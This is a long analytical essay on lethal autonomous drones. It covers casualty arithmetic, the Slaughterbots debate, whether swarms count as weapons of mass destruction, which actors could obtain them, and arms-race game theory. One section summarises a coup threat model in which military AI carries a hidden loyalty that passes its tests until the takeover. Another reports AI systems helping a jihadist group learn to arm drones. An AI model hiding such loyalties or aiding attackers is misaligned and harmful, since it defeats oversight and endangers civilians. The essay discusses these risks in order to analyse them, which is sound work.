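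The clearest case from 2026 is the strike on Zaporizhzhia, where about six drones killed three people. That is about 0.5 deaths per drone, compared with 0.075 in the example, but the three people were not the target. Kokhanovskyy's unverified account of the ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar would give about 0.2 deaths per drone, though there may have been few people in the area. We can't tell from either case what a thousand such drones would do in a city, because defences, crowds and shared software faults all matter more at that scale.

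No confirmed attack by autonomous weapons has killed even a hundred people. Drones kill very large numbers of soldiers in Ukraine each year, but mostly one or a few at a time, with a pilot flying each drone.

### The quarrel over *Slaughterbots*

Russell and the Future of Life Institute turned the scaling argument into a film in November 2017. In *Slaughterbots*, an executive shows off palm-sized drones that recognise faces and carry a small explosive charge. He boasts that $25 million worth of them can kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder politicians and student activists. The institute showed the film at the CCW's meeting in Geneva that month, and it had over 70 million views across social media by the end of 2018, according to Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*

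At today's prices, $25 million would not buy enough drones to kill half a city, as the executive in the film claims. The Fourth Law's figures for its guidance module imply that an ordinary attack drone costs between $750 and $1,500. At $1,000 each, $25 million buys 25,000 drones, which would kill about 1,900 people under the illustrative values. Killing half the population of a city of a million for that money would require drones that cost $50 each and never fail. But an attack that killed 1,900 people would still be one of the worst terrorist attacks in history, so the film could be right to raise concern even if it is wrong about the price.

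Paul Scharre, who works on autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, criticised the film that December in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In the article's opening, which is on CNAS's site as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he grants that a world in which terrorists could unleash such swarms would be terrible, but calls the film "very much science fiction". He accepted that the basic technology exists but rejected four assumptions, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), as "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful": governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones to use as WMD; there is no effective defence against them; governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists; and terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

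His best evidence was that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and ensnare small drones. He thought something as simple as chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. However, the film shows larger drones blasting through walls to let the small ones in. Scharre's answer was layered defences, so that an attacker who breaks through one barrier meets another. He also thought a ban wouldn't stop terrorists from making crude weapons.

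The first assumption is partly about whether governments would want millions of tiny drones, even if factories could produce them. Armies mostly need to destroy vehicles, guns and trenches, and a drone that can only kill an unprotected person at very close range isn't much use against most of these. Missiles would also be more dependable for threatening an enemy's cities. But even a government that plans no massacre could create the danger by ordering a great many anti-personnel drones for ordinary battles, since somebody could later use them against civilians.

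Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in January 2018 that the Switchblade, an American loitering munition designed for use against people, was already in mass production. This was a fair answer to the claim that no government would mass-produce small lethal drones, but it didn't show that governments wanted them as WMD. The Switchblade, with a wingspan of 0.6 metres, is much bigger than the drones in the film, and its operator picks the target. The four also said that many other experts found the WMD scenario plausible, and that it was wishful thinking, at best, to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer.

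### Prices and production since then

Events have supported Russell's view on production. Bondar's estimate of Ukraine's AI-guided drones implies that the country bought about two million drones of all kinds in a year, which few people in 2017 would have expected of a middle-income country under bombardment. On the illustrative values, two million drones launched at unprotected people would kill 150,000. The cost of a precision strike has also fallen, by a factor of between ten and a hundred according to *Drones* (2024), a post on the technology blog DSHR.

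But the same post notes that the war had not yet produced slaughterbots. Ukraine bought its drones to fight an army, and pilots steer most of them. No government is known to have ordered an arsenal for killing a city's population. Three years after the film, one commenter on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, an online essay, argued that nobody was publicly developing such drones, which suggested that they were not that easy to make or that useful. The reports from Chasiv Yar and Zaporizhzhia weaken this argument somewhat, because small armed drones that choose their own targets may now exist, but it still applies to palm-sized drones that recognise faces.

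Making the explosive lethal is the easier problem. In 2018 a Swiss government research centre fired a tiny explosive charge at a model of a human head and concluded that a victim would have little chance of surviving. But the model was stationary, so the test did not show whether a drone could get into position beside the head of someone who is running, wearing a helmet or standing behind a window. The third number in the formula covers this, and there is almost no public evidence for it.

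### Defence and its costs

Scharre was right that defences would appear. Defenders stopped 92 percent of 810 drones in one night, and both armies in Ukraine now hang nets over supply roads, similar to the chicken wire he described. Kallenborn also lists machine guns, lasers, high-powered microwaves that burn out a drone's electronics, jamming, false data and drones that attack other drones. He cites an inventory of 537 counter-drone systems on the market by 2020, but warns that some of the more ambitious defences were still in development or rarely used.

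The 92 percent figure comes from a country that has spent years building an air-defence network against the Shahed, a large, fairly slow drone that flies a long way over defended territory. A small drone launched a few kilometres from a crowd gives defenders far less time. Jamming has also become less useful as drones have stopped needing a radio link, which Choussat compares to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics.

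The cost of defence depends heavily on the weapon used. A Patriot missile costs around four million dollars and a Shahed some tens of thousands, so a defender who relied on Patriots would run out of money, or more likely missiles, long before the attacker did. Interceptor drones, which cost a few thousand dollars each, have made the cost ratio against Shaheds much more favourable to the defender. They would still cost more than a $1,000 quadcopter, but a defender can reasonably spend $3,000 to stop a drone that might kill someone.

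Putting defences in the right place is often harder than paying for them. An attacker can send every drone to one stadium or district, while a government that doesn't know the target has to protect every stadium and district. Guns and interceptors also need time for each shot. If a gun takes five seconds to destroy a drone and has the drones in range for one minute, it can stop only 12. Nets don't have this limit, but no city can put them over every street. If civilians get a warning, their best defence may be to go indoors, which costs almost nothing and makes them much harder to find.

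Modelling also gives mixed results. Kallenborn cites a simulation by Loc Pham in which eight drones attacked an American destroyer and four hit it. That would be an arrival share of 0.5 against one of the best-defended targets at sea. Jamming equipment that was already available cut the number of hits significantly, but a crowd in a city square would have no such equipment.

Scharre was therefore right that effective defences were possible, and the film is misleading in showing a world without any. But defences in some places don't protect everyone, and Russell's argument requires only that one large crowd be poorly defended. Scharre's other two assumptions, that terrorists could get the weapons and coordinate a large attack, are about who the attacker is.

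### Are such swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drones and weapons of mass destruction (WMD), has made the most detailed case for calling some drone swarms WMD. Like the Institute for the Study of War, he counts drones as a swarm only if they communicate with one another. He applies the WMD label to armed, fully autonomous swarms, which move and select targets by themselves. He excludes most swarms because many are unarmed and others leave the targeting to a person.

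Classifying autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction (WMD) could have practical effects. The Seabed Treaty bans states from placing WMD on the ocean floor, and the Outer Space Treaty bans them from celestial bodies, but neither defines the term. Public opinion also responds to WMD. Kallenborn cites a 2012 poll in which 17 percent of Americans wanted military involvement in Syria, but 63 percent wanted it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons against its people. If swarms were also considered WMD, their use against civilians might provoke a similar reaction.

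One study found 20 definitions of weapons of mass destruction in the American government alone, so Kallenborn instead identifies three traits that set nuclear, chemical and biological weapons apart from ordinary ones. Autonomous swarms have two of them. Swarms can cause harm on a large scale, because an attacker can keep adding drones until the swarm passes any threshold. They also can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. A camera might tell a rifle from a rake, but a man with a rifle may be a farmer, and a soldier may be too badly wounded to be a lawful target. The third trait is harming the body in unusual ways, as nerve agents and radiation do. Swarms lack it because drones use ordinary explosives and bullets.

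Scale alone doesn't distinguish drones from conventional bombers. Kallenborn writes that 10,000 drones carrying large bombs and missiles would meet virtually any threshold, but so would 10,000 bombers, and nobody reclassified conventional bombs after they killed tens of thousands of people in Tokyo in 1945. Only Russell's point distinguishes the two, since a small group could never fly 10,000 bombers. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Kallenborn also cites the chip maker Intel's 2018 display of 2,018 drones as evidence that scaling is easy, remarking that they could have inflicted mass casualties if each had carried a bomb. But light-show drones follow a planned route and don't have to search for people or survive an enemy's defences, which are the hard parts of the formula.

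Scharre's description of the weapons in *Slaughterbots* as "actually fairly discriminate" counts against the second shared feature. A drone that kills only the student activists on a list does distinguish between people, though for a criminal purpose. Kallenborn himself fears that a genocidal government could use swarms to pick out people by visible ethnic features, which would also require some ability to discriminate. The strongest moral objection to the weapons may therefore be that they would accurately kill the people a murderer selects, and this objection doesn't depend on the inaccuracy that Kallenborn puts at the centre of his definition.

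Kallenborn concludes in his study that these weapons are less lethal than traditional WMD and would make a poor strategic deterrent, since an enemy with defences may not believe the threat. In *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, a recorded talk, he compares them to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and potentially low-yield nuclear weapons. Chemical weapons killed about 90,000 people in the First World War. An attacker would need 1.2 million drones to match that on the illustrative values, but the chemical deaths came from many attacks over several years. The comparison is more plausible for a single chemical attack, although it is between a future swarm and weapons that armies have already used.

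*Swarming Drones*, a later book chapter by Kallenborn, reports that in May 2021 Israel became the first state to use a drone swarm in combat. It also stresses that swarms need a strong industrial base and that enemies can attack the information passing between the drones. Both constraints reduce the danger from small groups of attackers, but they apply less to drones that attack separately. Such drones could be just as deadly in a dense crowd, so it seems arbitrary to reserve the label for swarms that communicate.

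Viveros Álvarez (2024) adopted the argument in *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction* while serving on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Weber (2023), in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*, attributes WMD potential to autonomous weapons in general and accuses armed forces and arms companies of playing down the danger by presenting the weapons as precise and clean. That accusation may well be true of the advertising, but it isn't evidence for a high death toll. The WMD label matters for treaties and public opinion, but it doesn't change any of the four numbers.

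### From thousands of deaths to a global catastrophe

An attack that killed several thousand people would be a historic atrocity, but it would not threaten humanity. In a chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people across several regions within a period of minutes to several years, though they admit that any threshold is contestable. With the illustrative values, killing a million people would require about 13 million drones. Ukraine, which buys two million a year, would need between six and seven years to buy that many. At $1,000 each, the drones alone would cost $13 billion.

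A rich government could afford that, so money isn't the only obstacle. Maas and colleagues think swarms are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term because production limits and costs make them uncompetitive with existing weapons of mass destruction. A state that wanted to kill a million people would probably use nuclear weapons if it had them. They find a much greater danger in the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons. However, their threshold for a catastrophe allows for deaths over a war lasting several years. Autonomous drones could contribute to a million deaths in such a war, much as rifles and artillery have in others, even if no single attack killed that many people.

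Killing everyone on Earth, roughly 8.2 billion people, would take about 110 billion drones under the same assumptions. At $1,000 each, they would cost $110 trillion, which is close to what the world economy produces in a year. Both figures are too low, because survivors would hide and scatter, so the share of drones that found anyone would keep falling.

Alexey Turchin, who studies threats to human survival, has set out conditions under which drones could become a global catastrophic risk. They include a price below one dollar per drone and defences that lag behind attack. At a dollar each, 110 billion drones would cost $110 billion, which is within the military budget of a great power. But nobody can make a drone for anywhere near a dollar that can fly to a person, recognise them and kill them. Turchin thinks killer drones are more likely to add to global instability than to cause a catastrophe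 by themselves.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a path to near-extinction with far fewer drones. Hostile states hand border defence to fleets of tens of millions of drones, programmed to retaliate whenever the other side crosses a red line, and the exchanges grow into a global war. On the illustrative values, even 50 million drones would kill fewer than four million people if each could attack only once. Almost everyone would die only if the drones attacked repeatedly, factories kept replacing them, or the war led to famine or nuclear strikes, which would then cause most of the deaths.

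Much faster technological progress could change how many people one attack might kill. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on what might happen if AI greatly accelerated research, includes drone swarms among the technologies that could raise the risk of a global catastrophe, and notes that engineers can already build agile winged drones the size of a bumblebee. To be used in such an attack, a drone that small would still need enough power to travel, a way of finding people and something to kill them with, while remaining very light and cheap. Automated factories might eventually solve those problems, but they could also produce cheap interceptors, so if drone prices collapsed, more drones would be launched but a larger share would not necessarily reach their targets.

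## Who could get such weapons, and who would use them for mass killing?

Under the illustrative values above, killing a thousand people takes about 13,000 drones. Few people have both the wish to kill on that scale and a supply that large. The groups most eager to massacre strangers are mostly poor and in hiding, while the buyers who order drones by the hundred thousand are governments, which usually want them for fighting armies.

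### Cheap parts, and what is still hard to get

The Future of Life Institute's open letter predicted that autonomous weapons would reach terrorists because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare materials. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large, conspicuous plants can make, so inspectors know where to look. A drone's motors, cameras and batteries are ordinary consumer goods. The minicomputers in the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia cost a few hundred dollars, and anyone can copy a recognition program for free. A *Wired* article quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) notes that Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft give away machine-learning software that their own engineers use.

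Import controls don't fully prevent armed groups from getting drones. Nigeria strictly limits imports of civilian drones, but jihadists still used several armed drones against a base in Borno state in January 2026. La Nouvelle Tribune's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026) cites the researcher Malik Samuel, who says the fighters get their drones through smuggling networks.

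Scharre called *Slaughterbots* science fiction, but he thought the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons was "already too ubiquitous to stop". Russell told Breaking Defense that drone engineers he knew could build a weapon that finds and kills one person inside a building "as a class project". But he sees mass production as the real barrier. He argues that no spy agency could find every small workshop, though inspectors might find a factory.

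The comparison with nuclear material therefore applies to one drone but not to ten thousand. A group that obtained enough plutonium for a bomb would have got past the hardest obstacle to destroying a city. A group with one working drone would still need thousands more, each with its own explosive charge, the component that governments control most tightly. Ordering parts in bulk, storing them and recruiting helpers would all make the police more likely to notice. Testing may be the hardest part to do in secret. Software trained by machine learning fails in ways its makers can't predict. Russia and Ukraine have had years of war to find the faults in theirs, but a terrorist cell would have to rely on software it had barely tested.

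### What armed groups have done with drones

Ordinary armed drones have spread very quickly. In its 2025 review *What's driving conflict today?*, ACLED, a research group that records armed conflict worldwide, counts 469 non-state groups that used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. *Non-state armed groups in the sky*, published by the Danish Institute for International Studies in July 2024, put the number of non-state actors known to possess drones at just over 65. More groups should own drones than attack with them, so the two institutes presumably define a group differently; ACLED includes gangs and local militias.

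Islamic State made attacks with hobby drones famous in 2016 and 2017, when it dropped grenades from quadcopters on Iraqi troops around Mosul. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 90 percent of drone attacks by non-state actors still take place in the Middle East and North Africa. The best-equipped attackers there include the Houthis, who rule much of Yemen with Iranian support. One of their long-range drones killed a man in Tel Aviv in July 2024.

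The steepest recent increases have been in Colombia and the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. In Colombia, ACLED recorded 38 drone attacks in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry counted 61 and 333, according to The Guardian. La Nouvelle Tribune, citing ACLED, reports that Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), an al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel, carried out fewer than ten armed drone strikes in 2024 and about 80 in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the figure in ADF Magazine, an American military publication, of nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks for all of Africa in 2025. The sources agree that attacks rose severalfold, though their totals differ.

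Most of these attacks killed few people. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises a study of 221 weaponised drone incidents between 2021 and 2025 that researchers attributed to Mexican cartels and other criminals. Only 27 were fatal, and they killed 77 people. The targets were often armed men, and in Colombia they were mostly police, army patrols and rival groups. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) analysed 245 incidents in seven West and Central African countries between September 2023 and July 2026, and found that 69 percent struck fixed installations such as bases and militia camps.

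Hardly any of this seems to have involved autonomy, and none of these counts documents a drone that chose its own victims. The closest to a swarm was an attack in March 2026 by the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg separatist movement in Mali, which sent about 25 drones in two waves against a camp at Gao airport. Lyammouri and Milnes call this a swarm but explain in a footnote that it doesn't meet NATO's definition, which requires the drones to be autonomous and to communicate in flight. The FLA's videos also show operators adjusting a lock on a moving target, which suggests that the drones guided themselves only in the final approach, if at all. Outsiders can rarely tell how a drone found its target, so a few autonomous attacks could have gone unnoticed. The UN human rights office has warned, according to Anews, that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible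 to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them. The evidence so far doesn't show whether this forecast is right.

### Terrorists and criminal gangs

Some terrorists want to kill as many people as they can. In March 2024 four gunmen used rifles and fire to kill more than 130 people at a concert hall near Moscow, and NDTV's *Al-Qaida And ISIS Are Using AI Very Differently* describes how Islamic State supporters celebrated the deaths. On the illustrative values, killing that many people would have taken about 1,700 drones. A group that can recruit four men willing to shoot into a crowd has little reason to spend years on autonomous weapons.

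Drones offer more to an assassin, who has to get past bodyguards and may want to survive. In 2018 somebody tried to kill the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, with two exploding drones. Autonomy could make such attempts more dangerous, though assassination is a different kind of harm from mass killing. Cartels have even less motive for mass killing. They want territory and smuggling routes, and slaughtering a crowd would provoke the army to attack them without earning them any money.

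AI might supply skills that terrorists lack. An article in War on the Rocks argued that better AI, combined with the drone expertise terrorist groups already have, could let them acquire or develop autonomous weapons and cause mass destruction in Western cities. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects a subtler effect, that AI will make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier. The most direct evidence comes from Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, whose author interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group. They said they had used leading AI systems since 2023 to study failed attacks, among other things, and that AI had played an important role in learning to arm drones. These are the recollections of people who have left the group, and it is unknown how the group would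 have done without AI. The author adds that no such case has yet reached the level of a mass-casualty attack.

Skill may not be the main limit. From their modelling, Lyammouri and Milnes judge that a shortage of drones probably keeps the Sahel's armed groups from carrying out more damaging attacks. A chatbot cannot fix that shortage. JNIM, one of these groups, increasingly uses drones that drop a bomb and fly home, which preserves its stock. Most small autonomous weapons would destroy themselves in every attack, so they would suit such a group badly.

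Within weeks of an attack by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria, Scharre (2018) predicted in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* that non-state groups would launch larger and more autonomous attacks, but he doubted that these would reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction. His forecast has held up fairly well. Eight years later, an attack with 25 drones at Gao still counted as exceptional, and Lyammouri and Milnes name only Hezbollah, Hamas and Myanmar's opposition forces as having carried out similar attacks outside the region. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) reported that terrorism deaths fell worldwide in 2025, the year those 58 groups took up drones.

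### Militias and the states that supply them

A militia can get drones from a friendly government instead of smuggling them. In Sudan, the army has been fighting a paramilitary group called the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) since 2023. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) cites ACLED figures showing that drones killed at least 2,670 people there in 2025, including both soldiers and civilians. Drone deaths rose 600 percent from the previous year while attacks rose 81 percent, so the average attack killed nearly four times as many people as before. The article's explanation includes foreign supply but not autonomy. According to ACLED, the army gets drone technology from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt, while the RSF gets it through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates.

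Knowledge spreads along the same routes. CNN reported in September 2026 that about fifteen Ukrainian drone specialists were working with the FLA, and two of them said they trained fighters and helped to run operations. Kyiv had denied any involvement in Mali in 2024. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that no source connects JNIM directly with Ukrainian training, although JNIM and the FLA coordinated an attack on the town of Kidal in April. Lyammouri and Milnes say the time one group takes to copy another's new capability has fallen to as little as two months. ADF Magazine reports that al-Shabaab and the local branch of Islamic State in Somalia are both developing drones with Houthi help.

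The RSF also has a motive for mass killing. ACLED recorded more than 4,200 civilians killed in RSF attacks in the first eleven months of 2025, which it considers a likely undercount, and it describes some of the violence as ethnically motivated. But fighters willing to shoot civilians at close range did much of this killing, so autonomous weapons would help the RSF less than they would help a leader whose men might refuse. They would help such a militia mainly against people its fighters can't reach, for instance in a besieged city with good defences against piloted drones, such as jamming.

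Sponsors have given armed drones to their clients, though they have some reason to keep their best weapons at home, since a client may lose them, sell them or turn them on the sponsor. Weak governments can also buy weapons they can't build. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have all acquired armed Turkish drones while losing ground to insurgents, who sometimes capture equipment the army leaves behind.

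### Governments and soldiers who refuse

Only governments have bought small attack drones by the million, and governments carried out most of the largest massacres of the twentieth century. ACLED attributes 35 percent of violence against civilians in 2025 to state forces, up from 20 percent in 2020.

A ruler who orders a massacre still depends on many officers and soldiers to carry it out, and any of them may stall, warn the victims or change sides. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Autonomous weapons would carry out such an order unless somebody had programmed them not to, so a ruler with enough of them might need the consent of very few people.

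Autonomous weapons could make an order to attack a crowd more likely to be carried out, because fewer people would have to obey it. Suppose the order needs the cooperation of twenty commanders, each with a 90 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty obey is about 12 percent. If two technicians can launch drones instead, and each is as likely to obey, the chance is 81 percent. Real commanders don't decide independently, because they watch one another, and a ruler can replace those who refuse. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The army removed him, and other officers carried out the order.

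The strongest reply is that rulers have seldom lacked people willing to kill for them. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion of about 500 men offered to excuse anyone who didn't feel able to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. Only about a dozen men accepted at first. If ordinary policemen would kill even when they were allowed to refuse, autonomous weapons hardly seem necessary for genocide.

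This reply is convincing when the victims are a despised minority, but less so when troops have to fire on people they regard as their own, as in Moscow. Autonomous weapons would probably make more difference in crushing an uprising in the capital than in a genocide that a government's followers already support.

Autonomous weapons need technicians to charge, load and repair them, and technicians can refuse orders, as soldiers can. But there may be far fewer technicians than the riflemen these weapons replace, they may not know what the next flight is for, and they never have to look at the victims. A strike by maintenance crews might ground a fleet after a few days, but by then the crowd it was sent to attack would be dead or dispersed.

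### Coups with very few people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extended the argument about obedience to cover seizing power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. They point out that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers. If AI could do enough of their work, a few people, or even one, might be able to take over a country, including an established democracy.

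"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could insist that military AI systems obey him personally, with the excuse that the chain of command must be clear. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into the systems, which would pass their tests and serve their official owners until the coup. Or a few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan the takeover and break into other people's systems. Autonomous weapons matter most to the first two. The plotters wouldn't have to automate a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces didn't intervene.

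Secret loyalty also weakens the point about maintainers, because they would service the weapons without knowing about it. A plotter with no loyal troops might get a loyal force from software, and that danger remains even though history has many examples of people willing to kill.

The paper's argument is about AI systems far more capable than any drone now at the front. Nobody has staged a coup with autonomous weapons. Drones can kill protesters and frighten other units, but they can't run a ministry or persuade people to pay taxes, so a would-be dictator would need either many human collaborators or AI that had taken over much of the government's work. The paper's proposed remedies include military AI that refuses illegal orders, inspections for hidden loyalties, and rules that keep any one person from controlling too much of the force. AI built this way could check a leader better than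 a frightened conscript could, but the leader who most needs checking may also be the one who approves the design.

### Choosing victims by group

The open letter called autonomous weapons "ideal" for tasks including selectively killing a particular ethnic group. A later statement by the Future of Life Institute adds that weapons might also select targets by age, gender or religious dress. An article in Breaking Defense describes hypothetical drones programmed to kill everyone who looks white, black or Asian, and calls this "genocide by swarm".

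A camera could sort people by skin colour or clothing, but it would make many mistakes. Those mistakes would make the weapon unlawful for an army that wanted to spare civilians, but they might not deter a killer who considers bystanders expendable. A bigger difficulty for ethnic killers is that their targets often look much like them. In Rwanda in 1994, the killers relied on identity cards and on neighbours who knew which families were Tutsi.

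Lists of people would therefore be more dangerous than faces alone. Breaking Defense mentions the theft of personal data on 22.1 million American federal employees, contractors and relatives from a government office, and suggests that an enemy could use such records to choose victims. Governments hold far more data than that on their own citizens, often including photographs and addresses. Militias rarely have such data, and they don't need it where a persecuted group lives in its own villages. So automated selection by ethnicity would make the most difference to a government hunting a minority scattered through a large, mixed city.

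### Which hands are the wrong ones?

On present evidence, governments and the militias they arm are a greater worry than the thief or terrorist suggested by the institute's explainer, which warns of autonomous weapons in the hands of "the wrong person". In the next few years, these weapons seem most likely to kill large numbers of civilians in a war like Sudan's, because the fighters there already attack civilians and foreign suppliers keep replacing their drones. Only a government, or a faction that had captured part of one, could buy, test and store enough autonomous weapons to kill many thousands of people at once. Such a government might not need autonomy to do that, so the danger autonomy adds is hard to estimate.

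Terrorists' access to such weapons depends on what these larger buyers do. Terrorist groups are unlikely to manufacture 13,000 reliable autonomous drones, but they might steal or buy some from an army that had ordered a million.

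## Does military competition push states to give up human control?

An army might order a million autonomous weapons mainly because it expects a rival to do the same. But states can compete hard over drones and still keep people in charge of them. Whether competition also weakens human control depends on what each government gains by letting its weapons attack without a person's approval, and on what it expects its rival to do.

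### A game with two states

Suppose two hostile states, A and B, each decide whether to require a person to approve every attack or to let their weapons attack without approval. Delegating the decision lets a weapon react sooner and keep working when the enemy jams its radio link, but it also leads to more mistakes. The table shows how much each state values each outcome, with A's number first.

| | B keeps human approval | B delegates |
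|---|---|---|
| A keeps human approval | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps human approval, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by delegating. If B delegates, A gets 1 by keeping human approval and 2 by delegating too. Whatever B does, A does better by delegating, and the same is true of B. So both delegate and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept human approval. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither government has misjudged the danger, so explaining it more clearly wouldn't change their choices.

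The game changes if a state that delegates alone gets only 2 instead of 4, perhaps because its weapons hit its own troops or because it loses the use of allied bases after an accident. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, raised both possibilities in a letter about American systems. If the other state shows restraint, A now does best to show restraint too, which gives it 3 rather than 2. If the other state delegates, A still does best to delegate. Mutual restraint is therefore stable if each state trusts the other to maintain it.

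The payoffs also determine how much trust restraint requires. If A thinks B will keep human approval with probability *p*, keeping approval is worth an average of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, to A. Delegating is worth 2 whatever B does, so restraint is the better choice for A if *p* is above one half. If delegating alone were worth 2.5, *p* would have to be above two thirds, and if it were worth 3 or more, no amount of trust would make restraint the better choice. A false report that B has already delegated could lower *p* enough to bring about the outcome that both states wanted to avoid.

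### Which game states are in

The pressure to give up human control probably differs from weapon to weapon. Navies let guns such as the Phalanx fire at incoming missiles without human approval, and would have had good reason to do so even if no rival had done the same. Speed is less useful in a weapon that searches for people in a town, and its mistakes do more harm. A mistake with nuclear weapons could be fatal to both sides, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them.

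Whether a state gains by cheating also depends on how long the cheating goes unnoticed. Say the two states play ten rounds with the original table, in which a lone delegator gets 4, and each plans to show restraint until it catches the other delegating, then delegate for good. If both stick to restraint, each earns 30 points. A state that instead cheats from the start and goes unnoticed for three rounds earns 3 × 4 + 7 × 2 = 26, which is less than it would have earned through restraint. If it goes unnoticed for seven rounds, it earns 34.

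Verification is a serious problem for autonomous weapons. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not a drone's software settings, so governments have trouble proving their own restraint or checking a rival's.

States choose how carefully to test a weapon as well as whether to delegate. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a similar choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), where teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the safety level the team chose. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. Teams also feel some enmity towards one another. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory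 as with its own, and at 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as the disaster.

When there are two teams and each knows the other's capability, the trailing team could always win by cutting its own safety, and it will do so if it prefers a risky victory to a safe defeat. The leader therefore has to cut safety until overtaking it is no longer worth the risk. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60 percent, and at an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

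Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams and, more surprisingly, better information about capabilities can increase the danger. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners that a team without this information may lack.

The model fits weapons only loosely. No single drone wins everything for the side that fields it first, and a faulty one doesn't harm both sides equally. An army has more reason to be careful than the teams in the model if a faulty drone mostly endangers the soldiers who launch it, but may have less reason if it mostly endangers foreign civilians.

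### What the United States did in 2026

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, described nearly the same trade-off in January 2026. He predicted a race in military AI in which the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR carried by KJZZ. By alignment he presumably meant how well an AI system does what its owners intend.

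In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to fire at. It didn't announce the change, but Bloomberg reporters saw the text and described it in June, in an article republished by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and predicts a shift to systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

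A state in the right-hand column of the table, which expects its rival to delegate, would reason this way. However, the chapter describes what may become necessary and doesn't order anyone to field anything. The doctrine also cautions against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it leaves commanders responsible for obeying the laws of war whatever tools they use.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on 5 June, has more force. It tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also accuses America's competitors of using AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The public text gives no evidence for this, but if American officials believe it, they have a reason to delegate even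 in the version of the game where trust would otherwise restrain both sides.

The memorandum also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action as needed. A weapon that attacks on its own while somebody watches could meet that standard, so the requirement doesn't preserve human approval of each attack. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, treats the memorandum mainly as a push for faster adoption. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, the American electronic spy agency, sees the memorandum's purpose as managing the government's dependence on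 AI companies. The two readings are compatible, and human approval isn't the memorandum's main concern in either.

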